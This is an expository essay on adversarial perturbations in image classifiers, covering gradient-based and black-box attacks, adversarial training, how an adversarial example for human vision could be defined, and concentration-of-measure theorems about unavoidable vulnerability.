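# Can human vision be fooled by adversarial perturbations, and would access to the brain reveal them?

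## What are adversarial perturbations, and how does access to a classifier help to find them?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, deliberately computed to make a classifier give a different answer. The best-known cases come from image recognition. A program labels a photograph correctly, someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to notice, and the program then gives the photograph an unrelated label, often with high confidence. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported the effect in deep neural networks, the many-layered trained programs behind most modern image recognition. In the paper's illustration, the network AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich, although the photographs were hard to tell from the originals.

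People who look at pictures perturbed to fool a classifier still see what the original showed. Researchers disagree about why. Some think that human vision has the same weakness but nobody has had the means to exploit it, while others think that it has no such weakness in general. They also disagree about what would count as an adversarial perturbation for a person. Researchers take the terms of this debate, and much of its geometry, from work on machines.

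### Images as points in a space

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers. Images in recognition research are commonly 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel for red, green and blue, so the list has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Image files usually hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers often rescale these to run from 0 to 1, which makes each step 1/255, or about 0.004. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 150,528 numbers fix a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

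A classifier is a function that takes an image, represented as a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set. Most networks compute a score for every class and return the class with the highest score. Each label covers some region of the space of possible images, and the decision boundary is the set of images at which the label switches from one class to another. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an ordinary image that moves it across that boundary.

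The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. The perturbation budget, written epsilon, is the largest change that an attacker may make. Interpreting it requires knowing both the norm and the pixel scale. For example, a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale is a budget of 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale.

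The same change can have very different sizes under the two norms. If every value in the image shifts by 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is between two and three steps on the file's scale, the L-infinity size is 0.01 and the L2 size is 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. That is still small for this space, where the greatest possible L2 distance, from an all-black image to an all-white one, is about 388. Two photographs from ImageNet, a large research collection of labelled pictures, are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance, according to the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*.

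Neither norm measures what people notice. An L2 limit of 3.9 allows a faint change across the whole picture, but it also allows five black pixels to turn white. Sliding a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can far exceed that limit and leave it looking the same. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) accept that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and use the standard norms because earlier work did.

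### Why direction matters more than size

The simplest classifier, a linear one, multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant, and gives one label if the total is positive and another if it is negative. If such a classifier has 150,528 weights, each either 0.01 or -0.01, we can raise each pixel value by 0.01 where its weight is positive and lower it by 0.01 where its weight is negative. Each change adds only 0.0001 to the total, but together they add about 15.

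If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down, the contributions are as large as before, but about half are positive and half negative, so they nearly cancel. The average effect is zero, and the typical effect is 0.0001 × √150,528, or about 0.04. The two changes are the same size by either norm, but the first moves the score 388 times as far.

For example, an aligned change of about 0.0033 per value, less than one step on the file's scale, moves an image with a score of 5 to the boundary. A typical random change would have to exceed 1 per value to do the same, which is more than any image's values can change.

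The argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They point out that the effect of the aligned change is the budget times the average weight size times the number of inputs, so it grows with the number of pixel values even though the limit on each value stays fixed. They also tried it on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after an aligned change of 0.25 per value. (That is a large budget, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people read them without difficulty.)

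Networks show a similar gap between adversarial and random changes. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, one small digit-reading network mislabelled every digit after an adversarial change with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, but none after random noise of size 0.1. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that a change in a random direction must generally be roughly √d times as large in L2 norm as the smallest adversarial one to alter the label, where d is the number of dimensions. The proof covers linear classifiers and those whose decision boundary curves only slightly.

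In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extended the result to limits on how much each pixel value can change. But if a classifier relies on only one pixel value, the factor is 1, and computing the direction gains the attacker nothing. The attacker gains an advantage when the classifier relies on very many values, as is typical for a linear classifier with randomly drawn weights.

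Random noise is therefore a poor test for adversarial perturbations. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A test of a million trials has less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

Deep networks are not linear, and how well the linear explanation applies to them is contested. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version and found that the target class's score rose almost in proportion to the distance covered. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the linear pieces that in effect make up many networks, found more bends along the adversarial direction than along random ones, and took this to refute the linear explanation. The two findings may be compatible, since a curve with many small bends can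 still be nearly straight. The worked example shows how tiny changes can add up, but it does not settle why trained networks are vulnerable.

### Following the gradient

In a linear classifier, the weights give the best direction, and it is the same for every image. In a network, the direction differs from image to image, and an attacker finds it from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each pixel value rises. Engineers train a network by measuring its error as a number called the loss, computing how the loss changes with each internal weight, and adjusting the weights to reduce it. An attacker can carry the same calculation back to the pixels and adjust the image to increase the loss. This takes little computation, because one backward pass through the network yields all 150,528 numbers.

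Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient once. They moved every pixel value by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and a budget of 0.007 was enough to make the network GoogLeNet label a panda a gibbon. The standard attack since then takes many smaller steps. This is projected gradient descent, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made into a benchmark:

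1. Pick a random starting image within the budget around the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that now lies further from the original than the budget allows, or that falls outside the valid pixel range. This is the "projection".
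5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times, then check the label. If it has not changed, start again from another random point.

In symbols, with $x^t$ for the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ for the step size, $L$ for the loss, $\theta$ for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label and $\Pi$ for the projection, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

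Taking several steps works better than taking one because the gradient changes as the image changes. Mądry and colleagues also ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that no method using only gradients would do much better, although they do not rule out rare, isolated images with much higher loss. When any attack of this type fails, an adversarial perturbation may still exist within the budget, because the search may have missed it.

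The procedure described so far is untargeted, meaning that it accepts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a class in advance and lowers the loss for that class instead. Targeted attacks need larger changes, but on ordinary networks the difference is small in absolute terms. Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, and succeeded on all 1,000 test images. The average L-infinity change was 0.004 for any wrong label, 0.006 for a randomly chosen target, and 0.01 for the class that the network had rated least likely. In the L2 norm, the averages were 0.32, 0.96 and 2.22, while the greatest possible distance between two images is about 518 (the network takes slightly larger images).

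### Attacking without seeing inside

Projected gradient descent requires white-box access, which means knowing enough about a system's internal workings to compute its gradients. For a network, that means knowing its architecture and all its weights. An attacker with black-box access can only present inputs and observe the answers.

An attacker can get around this by estimating the gradient from outside. If the system reports graded scores, the attacker can change one pixel value slightly, record how the score changes, and repeat this for every other value. Estimating a single gradient this way takes more than 150,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues list several methods that need fewer, and one that uses only the final label. The label-only method often finds perturbations about as small as those found by the best white-box attacks, but it needs many more queries.

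They also recommend such methods as a check on gradient masking, in which a classifier appears robust because an attack cannot find useful gradients, although adversarial perturbations exist. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a leading machine-learning conference accepted a group of defences in 2018, and researchers soon showed that the whole group relied on gradient masking and could therefore be circumvented.

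The other way is to use the gradients of a surrogate model in place of the target's. The attacker computes a perturbation on the surrogate and then tests the perturbed image on the target. If the target misclassifies it too, the perturbation has transferred. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this to a network that the company MetaMind hosted online. They used the remote network to label a small set of images and trained a surrogate on those labels. Then they used the surrogate's gradients to generate new images in the directions where its output varied most, labelled these with the remote network, retrained the surrogate, and repeated the cycle. The surrogate only had to place its decision boundaries roughly where the target's were, even if it was not an accurate classifier. The remote network mislabelled 84.24% of the images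 that they then perturbed with the surrogate's gradients.

The surrogate can be a different kind of system from the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) showed in *Transferability in Machine Learning* that perturbations transfer between different families of classifier, including decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions and have no useful gradient. But when Szegedy and colleagues compared six classifiers of digits, the rate at which perturbations made for one caused errors on another ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

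### Training against the attack

The most direct defence builds the attack into training. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst* loss small, where "worst" means the highest loss that any change within the budget can produce:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

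The attacker solves the inner maximum by choosing the changes $\delta$, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing the weights $\theta$. Throughout training, the trainer perturbs each batch of images with projected gradient descent, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. This produces a robustified network, whose answers are no longer easily changed by small perturbations. The strength of the attack used in training matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the one-step attack and a large budget, the networks learned to resist that attack but remained defenceless against the many-step one.

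Their 2017 results on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, also give a rough measure of how much access helps an attacker. The network trained to resist perturbations labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under a seven-step attack that used the network's own gradients and could change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. When the same attack used the gradients of an independently trained copy, accuracy was 64.2%. With the gradients of a copy trained only on ordinary pictures, it was 86.0%, so the network would have seemed nearly immune if tested only with perturbations taken from ordinary networks.

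Networks fail under attacks of this kind, and people appear not to. But only the networks have faced attacks computed from their own gradients.

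## What would count as an adversarial perturbation for a person?

When GoogLeNet labelled an altered picture of a panda a gibbon, it was wrong because people still saw a panda. People supply the correct labels for image-recognition networks, so they can also judge when a network has made a mistake. If a person takes the network's place, there is no separate judge. If the correct label for a picture is whatever people say it shows, then people cannot mislabel it, and an adversarial perturbation for people is impossible by definition.

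A formal version of this objection appears in the work of Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. They write $h(x)$ for a classifier's answer to an input $x$, $c(x)$ for the correct answer, and $x'$ for the altered input. They find three definitions of a successful perturbation in the literature:

- The answer changes: $h(x') \neq h(x)$.
- The answer differs from the correct answer for the original: $h(x') \neq c(x)$.
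- The answer differs from the correct answer for the altered input: $h(x') \neq c(x')$.

They recommend comparing the answer with $c(x')$, because only that comparison guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the input it received. But if $h$ and $c$ are the same function, no alteration of any size can cause such a mistake. Under the other two definitions, the same flawless classifier can still count as fragile. The objection therefore works against only the definition that uses $c(x')$. That definition is also hard to apply to machines, because researchers usually lack correct labels for altered inputs, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out.

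Two groups that made altered pictures for people raise the objection that people can't be fooled if human judgment defines the correct label. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, reply that an adversarial image is one designed to cause a mistake, and that the definition doesn't require disagreement with human judgment. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial images for the primate brain*, accept that adversarial images "cannot exist for humans" if humans assign the correct labels, and instead base their definition on how much an image changes from an original that people classify without ambiguity. Both replies need a standard of error other than people's labels for the altered image.

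### Four standards of error

Elsayed and colleagues print a photograph of a cat and a version of it that they perturbed to look like a dog. Most of their altered pictures misled people only at a brief glance, but they report that this one has a strong effect even on people who look for a long time. If a viewer says the altered picture shows a dog, whether the viewer is wrong depends on which standard we use.

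We could judge answers by what stood in front of the camera, but this standard works only together with a limit on how much of the picture may change. If the camera photographed a cat, "dog" is a mistake even if every viewer says it. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, defends a standard of this type, in which the correct answer comes from experts or accurate physical measurements rather than from the average person. But nobody photographed the altered picture. Elsayed and colleagues point out that it probably no longer corresponds to any real scene, and that it is hard to say what its real class would be. Keeping the original photograph's label doesn't solve this, because someone could repaint the cat photograph until it was identical to a photograph of a dog, and it would be odd to insist that everyone who then saw a dog was mistaken.

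We could instead compare the viewer's answer with what the same viewer said about the unaltered photograph. A viewer who said "cat" before and says "dog" now has changed their answer, and the picture counts. This is easy to measure and does not require anyone to know what the altered picture "really" shows. The rule that Elsayed and colleagues adopt is close to it. They treat an altered picture as misclassified if the answer differs from the label that people gave to the clean one, and they assume that their changes are too small to alter the true class. (Their comparison is with the label supplied with the photograph, so a viewer who would have misread the original also counts as wrong.)

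The same viewer's judgment with unlimited time is a more demanding standard. By this standard, a viewer can be wrong, for example by saying "dog" after a glance and "cat" after a proper look. But it also rules out any perturbation whose effect lasts. If the viewer studies the altered cat for a minute and still says "dog", then "dog" counts as the correct answer. A weak perturbation whose effect fades as the person keeps looking would therefore count as adversarial, while a stronger one whose effect lasts would not.

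Using the majority's judgment as the standard has a similar result. One person can be wrong by disagreeing with the majority, but no perturbation can fool most people. If most viewers call the altered cat a dog, the few who still see a cat are wrong by this standard.

Judging answers against those given with unlimited time, or against the majority's, can reveal slips by hurried or unusual viewers. Both are poor standards for deciding whether human vision in general has adversarial perturbations, because a perturbation that fooled everyone, however long they looked, would count as a failure. Comparing answers with those given for the unaltered picture avoids this problem and seems the most workable of the four standards. Its weakness is that a changed answer need not be a mistake.

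Elsayed and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by studying tasks whose answers do not depend on human opinion, such as deciding whether a number is prime. People in a hurry would probably often get this wrong. That would show that an attacker can cause real errors in people, but object recognition would still have no standard of correctness independent of human opinion.

### Did the viewer change, or the picture?

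The mathematics of an attack does not distinguish a picture that fools the classifier from one that now shows something else. Researchers who want to explain a network's decision sometimes look for the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different decision, which they call a counterfactual explanation. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, shows that a single optimisation problem can yield both:

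$$\underset{x'}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'(f(x'), y).$$

Here $f$ is the network, $y$ is the desired answer, $d$ measures how far the input has moved, $d'$ measures how far the network's answer is from the desired one, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two distances. In one of Freiesleben's examples, a postal service uses a network to read handwritten digits. One solution changes the lower-left line that separates a 6 from a 5, and the network reasonably reads the result as a 5. Another scatters dots around a 0 and fools the network into reading that as a 5 too.

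Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, see an apparent paradox in the fact that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are produced by formally equivalent procedures, yet only the counterfactuals seem to explain anything. They conclude that the difference lies in what the changes mean. Freiesleben distinguishes the two by whether the new answer is wrong and by how close the altered input must be to the original. A person can check a network's answer by looking at the digit to see whether it is still a 0, but when a person is being tested, the only available judge is that same person.

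In practice, it is hard to tell whether a perturbation fools people or changes what the picture shows. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their pictures looked more dog-like when they computed the perturbation against more networks at once. They warn that the pictures may have come closer to fooling people, or may simply have become more like pictures of dogs. They leave open whether their altered cat is "objectively a dog" or a cat that people mistake for one.

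A limit on the size of the change helps, but "small" can mean at least three things: the change has a small norm, it goes unnoticed, or it leaves the object's identity intact. A change is often small in one sense but not in another. A change with a large norm can go unnoticed, as with the photograph slid sideways by one pixel. Borji points out that removing a few important edges can greatly alter what people see, even though the change has a small norm. The stroke that separates a 6 from a 5 is one such edge.

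Yuan and colleagues altered human faces to look like monkey faces, and compared their largest changes with the differences between unaltered faces in their collection. On the 0-to-255 pixel scale, the mean squared change was 100, while the mean squared difference between unaltered faces averaged about 7,000 and was never below 2,500. In root-mean-square terms, they changed pixel values by about 10 steps, whereas two unaltered faces differed by at least 50. This shows that they had not simply swapped in another face. It does not quite show that the altered picture was still of a human, because a few well-placed changes might be enough to turn a human face into a monkey face.

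Requiring that a change go unnoticed raises a special problem for people. Elsayed and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations for people cannot, by definition, be imperceptible, because a change in a person's answer is already a change in what the person perceives. This is right if "unnoticed" means that the person can't distinguish the two pictures. If a person calls the original a dog 5% of the time and the altered version a dog 95% of the time, we can tell from the answers alone, with 95% accuracy, which picture the person saw, so the pictures are distinguishable to that person. But someone who sees only the altered picture may not know it was altered, and a change that goes unnoticed in this weaker sense can still have a large effect.

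When a network is attacked, the observer who should notice nothing is a person, while the observer who should give the wrong answer is the network. Requiring a perturbation to fool a person who cannot detect it in any way is therefore stricter than anything required for a network. A limit on the norm of the perturbation can apply equally to both, but such limits vary a great deal. Elsayed and colleagues mostly allowed changes of 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, a size they chose to be noticeable on the screen. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, ask for an effect at 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is about 2.5 on the 0-to-255 scale and less than a twelfth as much. Borji finds the effects of visible perturbations less surprising, and remarks that one could perhaps keep increasing the change until people made the desired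 mistake. That is a good reason to state the limit with every claim, but a weaker reason to dismiss visible changes altogether, since a person can notice faint speckles on a cat without seeing any reason to call it a dog.

### Observers whose answers vary

An ordinary trained network gives the same answer each time it receives the same image. People do not, and their answers also depend on what they have just seen. So for a person, "the answer changes" has to be a statement about probabilities. Let $p(t \mid x)$ be the probability that an observer, shown picture $x$ under fixed viewing conditions, gives answer $t$. A perturbation $\delta$ within the budget is adversarial towards $t$ if

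$$p(t \mid x+\delta) - p(t \mid x) \ge s,$$

where $s$ is a shift chosen in advance.

The choice of $s$ matters because a rise in "dog" answers from 3% to 8% can be statistically reliable even though nearly everyone still sees a cat. Most readers who hear that a picture fools people would imagine a rise from 3% to 90%. One can also require a flip, a change in the most frequent answer. A shift is easiest to detect when people are already unsure, which is partly why Elsayed and colleagues showed their pictures so briefly. When people answer almost perfectly, a small effect on perception might never show up in their answers.

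Some of the shift may also be unrelated to the direction of the perturbation, because any change that degrades a picture will cause a few more errors. A fair test therefore compares the adversarial perturbation with a non-adversarial one of the same size. Elsayed and colleagues made theirs by flipping the adversarial perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph.

Averages across pictures can also hide differences between them. If half of all answers to a set of altered cat pictures are "dog", each picture may be called a dog half the time, or half of the pictures may be called dogs every time and the rest never. Researchers have to show the same picture more than once to distinguish these two cases. Yuan and colleagues showed each picture to their monkeys up to eight times and found that the pictures varied widely around the average.

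### Some images, most images, any image

Suppose that everyone agrees on a standard of error, a budget and a required shift. The statement that people have adversarial perturbations can still mean three different things:

- *Some to some*: there is at least one image that a perturbation within the budget can flip to at least one other class.
- *Most to some*: for most ordinary images, a perturbation within the budget can flip the image to at least one other class.
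- *Any to any*: for every image and every other class, a perturbation within the budget can flip the image to that class.

The some-to-some claim is nearly trivial. A photograph of a cat can be turned into one of a dog in at most 255 rounds by moving every pixel value one step per round, on the 0-to-255 scale, towards the corresponding value of the dog. An observer who always gives the same answer to the same picture, and who says "cat" to the first picture and "dog" to the last, must switch answers between two neighbouring pictures. Those two pictures differ by at most one step per pixel value, which is well within even the strict budget of 0.01. The same argument applies to any consistent observer, human or machine, who does not give the same answer to everything, so every such observer has a decision boundary with images right beside it.

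For an observer whose answers vary, the same argument shows that the most frequent answer must switch somewhere, but it doesn't guarantee a large shift in any one round. If the probability of "dog" rises from 5% to 95% over 255 rounds, at least one round must raise it by about 0.35 percentage points, but perhaps none raises it by much more. The some-to-some claim is therefore trivial if only the most common answer counts. Even one example would be a discovery if a single small change must turn a confident "cat" into a confident "dog".

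Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks showed that a tiny perturbation can make an ordinary network assign almost any image to almost any other class. Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no tiny perturbation can make people see an arbitrary image, such as one of bananas, as an arbitrary other class, such as a crocodile.

Wichmann and Geirhos clearly mean more than that the any-to-any claim is false. One photograph and one class that resist every perturbation would be enough to refute that claim, and people might still be vulnerable on most photographs. Wichmann and Geirhos think it very unlikely that people have any proper adversarial examples, and they say they would accept a single convincing case as proof that they were wrong. In such a case, the viewer would look straight at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, with a perturbation budget of 0.01, and then choose between "banana"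 and "crocodile". They do not say how often the viewer would have to answer "crocodile". Their position seems to be that no clear photograph can be flipped to an unrelated class by so small a change.

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations would shift people's choices within pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Yuan and colleagues worked mainly with human and monkey faces. Positive results in such experiments bear on whether many pictures can be moved to a *neighbouring* class, which lies somewhere between the some-to-some and any-to-any claims. Wichmann and Geirhos correctly object that the work by Elsayed and colleagues cannot test arbitrary classes, but this does not count against the finding itself. Researchers can therefore describe the same data correctly whether they say that adversarial perturbations affect people or that people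 have no adversarial perturbations.

On its own, the altered cat supports only the some-to-some claim. If the original was clearly a cat and most people confidently see a dog in the altered version, it supports a far from trivial version of that claim. It provides little evidence about what proportion of cat photographs would behave the same way, and none about crocodiles.

### Hard images, ambiguous images and illusions

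People misread pictures, but Wichmann and Geirhos reject three kinds of misreading as evidence that people are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

Hard images are unmodified pictures that observers are likely to get wrong. One popular collection is called "Natural Adversarial Examples", a name that Wichmann and Geirhos think, with good reason, is a mistake. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that affects the observer's answer to an image they had classified correctly. A hard image hasn't been changed, and often the observer never classified it correctly in the first place.

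For similar reasons, most visual illusions don't count as adversarial perturbations. The Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, is not a slightly altered version of something that people saw correctly. Wichmann and Geirhos add that illusions depend on particular stimuli, whereas a network's adversarial images can start from any picture. They allow that adversarial perturbations for people, if any exist, might count as a new type of illusion. Yuan and colleagues describe their own altered faces as a kind of illusion, in which a minimal change makes people reclassify a picture that was originally unambiguous. They distinguish this from pareidolia, such as seeing a face in a cloud, where the picture was misleading from the start. The two sides therefore largely agree that familiar illusions don't show that adversarial perturbations can fool people.

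Borji also distinguishes illusions from adversarial perturbations because illusions take great skill to make, while a single step along the gradient is often enough to fool a network. This reason seems weaker, because people who design illusions have no gradient to follow. The effort they need may reflect their lack of access to the brain rather than the robustness of human vision.

The exclusion of ambiguous images is more debatable. Wichmann and Geirhos have in mind pictures like the well-known drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck, and they include the cat that looks like a dog. They argue that adversarial perturbations are a problem for networks precisely because they exist for arbitrary images. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers the most-to-some or any-to-any claim from one odd picture. But their formal definition of an adversarial image requires only a correctly classified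 original, a change within the budget, and a different answer. Nobody discards a successful attack on a network because the original image was near the decision boundary.

The conjecture also becomes true by definition if we call a picture ambiguous whenever a small change can flip how people classify it, because then no unambiguous picture can ever be flipped. To avoid this, we have to establish ambiguity separately, by showing people the original on its own. Yuan and colleagues had a check of this type, since the people in their analysis misclassified only about 3% of the unaltered faces. It should not matter whether the *altered* picture is ambiguous, because a perturbation that succeeds half of the time will produce an ambiguous picture.

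Researchers have put the altered cat in several of these categories. Elsayed and colleagues present it as an adversarial image, and Borji includes a cat-to-dog picture from the same work among examples of visual illusions. Wichmann and Geirhos list it as an ambiguous image, which they describe as resembling both a cat and a dog. That is a good reason to set it aside if the original photograph also resembles both, but if only the altered version does, they are describing the effect of the perturbation.

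## Do mathematical theorems show that every classifier has them?

Nobody has attacked a person with gradients computed from that person's brain. A proof that every possible classifier has adversarial perturbations would show, without such an attack, that people have them too. In 2018, several groups published theorems that come close to this. The theorems assume nothing about how the classifier works, so they can cover a brain as well as a network or a table of answers. They do assume something about how images are distributed in the space of possible images, and whether they apply to people depends largely on that assumption.

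### Concentration of measure

The theorems use concentration of measure. In a high-dimensional space, if a set isn't extremely small, nearly all points lie close to it.

A sphere is the easiest case. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, the strip that reaches 0.01 north of the equator covers half a percent of the surface. A typical image has 150,528 values, so the matching sphere is the set of all points at distance 1 from the centre of a space with 150,528 dimensions. The squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026. Whichever direction we call north, the southern half of this sphere and the points within 0.01 of it cover everything except about one point in 20,000.

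The same is true of any other set that covers half the sphere, however scattered or jagged. An isoperimetric inequality shows that, among all sets of a given size on a sphere, a cap (the region around a pole, such as a half-sphere) has the fewest points within a given distance of it.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) applied this to an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first titled *Adversarial Spheres*. Each example is a random point on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which sphere the point is on. A simple rule classifies every point correctly by comparing its distance from the centre with 1.15.

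Their theorem limits how far the average point on the inner sphere can be from the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong. The limit depends only on the error rate and the number of dimensions. To see where it comes from, suppose that the errors form a cap, which keeps them as far as possible from everything else. A single coordinate of a random point roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. If the classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of the points, the edge of the cap lies at a height of about

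$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations beyond which the bell curve has only a share $\mu$ of its area. Half of all points lie on the cap's side of the equator, so at least half are within about this distance of an error.

For an error rate of one in a million, $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is 4.75. By this isoperimetric approximation, half of all points lie within about 0.21 of an error in 500 dimensions, and within about 0.012 in 150,528 dimensions. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. On an ordinary globe, by contrast, half of all points would be more than about 1.4 away from a cap covering a millionth of the surface.

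Greater accuracy helps surprisingly little. Cutting the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000 only doubles the distance to the nearest error. The theorem doesn't apply if the error rate is exactly zero, because then there are no errors to be near.

Gilmer and colleagues then trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. They searched for errors with projected gradient descent, but after each step they pulled the point back onto its own sphere so its correct label could not change. With altered photographs, it can be unclear whether the classifier failed or the picture became something else. On the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

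They also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with 500 axes. It classifies every point correctly if every axis ends between the two spheres. With unlimited training points, the network reached a perfect solution. With only a million, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but most of its axes ended outside the gap between the spheres. These deviations cancel out on a typical point, but an attacker can search for the rare points where they don't. Even when the network started from a perfect solution, further training introduced errors because it reduced the average loss while increasing the worst-case loss.

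In a further comparison of 60 networks of three designs, each network's average distance to an error was close to the maximum the theorem allows for its error rate. So networks can become much more robust on this task only by making far fewer errors.

Real images seem to behave differently. Gilmer and colleagues looked at MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and marked off a region containing 1% of the digits, at one end of the direction in which they vary most. The average digit was 6.59 away from this region in L2 norm. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. A classifier whose errors all fell in the marked region would make slightly more mistakes than this network, but they would be about five times as far from the average digit. Unlike points on a sphere, the digits vary much more in some directions than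 in others, which leaves room for errors far from most of them.

### Theorems about images

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) showed that the argument isn't limited to spheres. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of images, and there is a distance $b$ such that, whichever half of the images we pick, more than 99% of all images lie within $b$ of that half. If half of the images were further than $b$ from every error, more than 99% of all images would lie within $b$ of that half. Since 1% of images are errors, at least one error would be among them, which is a contradiction. So more than half of all images lie within $b$ of an error. By the same assumption, more than 99% of images lie within $b$ of those, and therefore within $2b$ of an error.

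This covers any collection of images that concentrates in this sense. Collections in which each pixel value varies independently of the others concentrate if we measure distance by the number of values changed. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether natural images concentrate.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, worked directly with pixel values between 0 and 1. They assume that no class packs its images too densely into any part of the space. Let $U$ be the greatest density of a class, on a scale where pure random static has a density of 1, and suppose that the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of all possible images. Then a random image from the class is either already misclassified or within L2 distance $\epsilon$ of an image with a different label, with probability at least

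$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

For static, where $U = 1$, a budget of 1 is enough to reach 99.97% of images. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, that budget changes each value by less than one step on the file's 0-to-255 scale.

Neighbouring pixels tend to match in photographs, unlike in static, so photographs occupy a minute part of the space and $U$ is enormous. Even if the photographs of one class evenly filled a region with the volume of a cube half as long on each side as the whole space, $U$ would be $2^{150{,}528}$, and the formula would guarantee nothing until the budget reached about 129. According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, that is about the distance between two ordinary ImageNet photographs. The theorem is still true, but it gives no reason to expect a small adversarial perturbation for photographs like these.

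The guarantee is weaker still when the limit applies to the change in each pixel value (the L-infinity norm). Suppose a classifier only checks whether one pixel value is above 0.5. Moving each value by up to 0.01 can change its answer on only 2% of random static images. Shafahi and colleagues found that their theorem could not be made much stronger for this norm, because some examples nearly reach its bound.

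Shafahi and colleagues also warn against attributing vulnerability to the number of dimensions itself. Replacing each pixel in an image of a digit with a block of identical pixels increases the number of dimensions, but the L2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier grows in proportion to the image's norm. Digits enlarged to 3,136 values were much harder to attack than CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 pictures. They conclude that the question in their title is ill-posed because the limit on robustness depends on the images, the norm and the strength of the attacker, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

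In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) make the more realistic assumption that images come from a generator, a function that turns a list of $d$ random numbers into a picture. The numbers might control lighting or the features of an object. The generator has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the numbers makes only a small change in the picture. Concentration of measure applies to the lists of numbers, and it also applies to the pictures because the generator is smooth.

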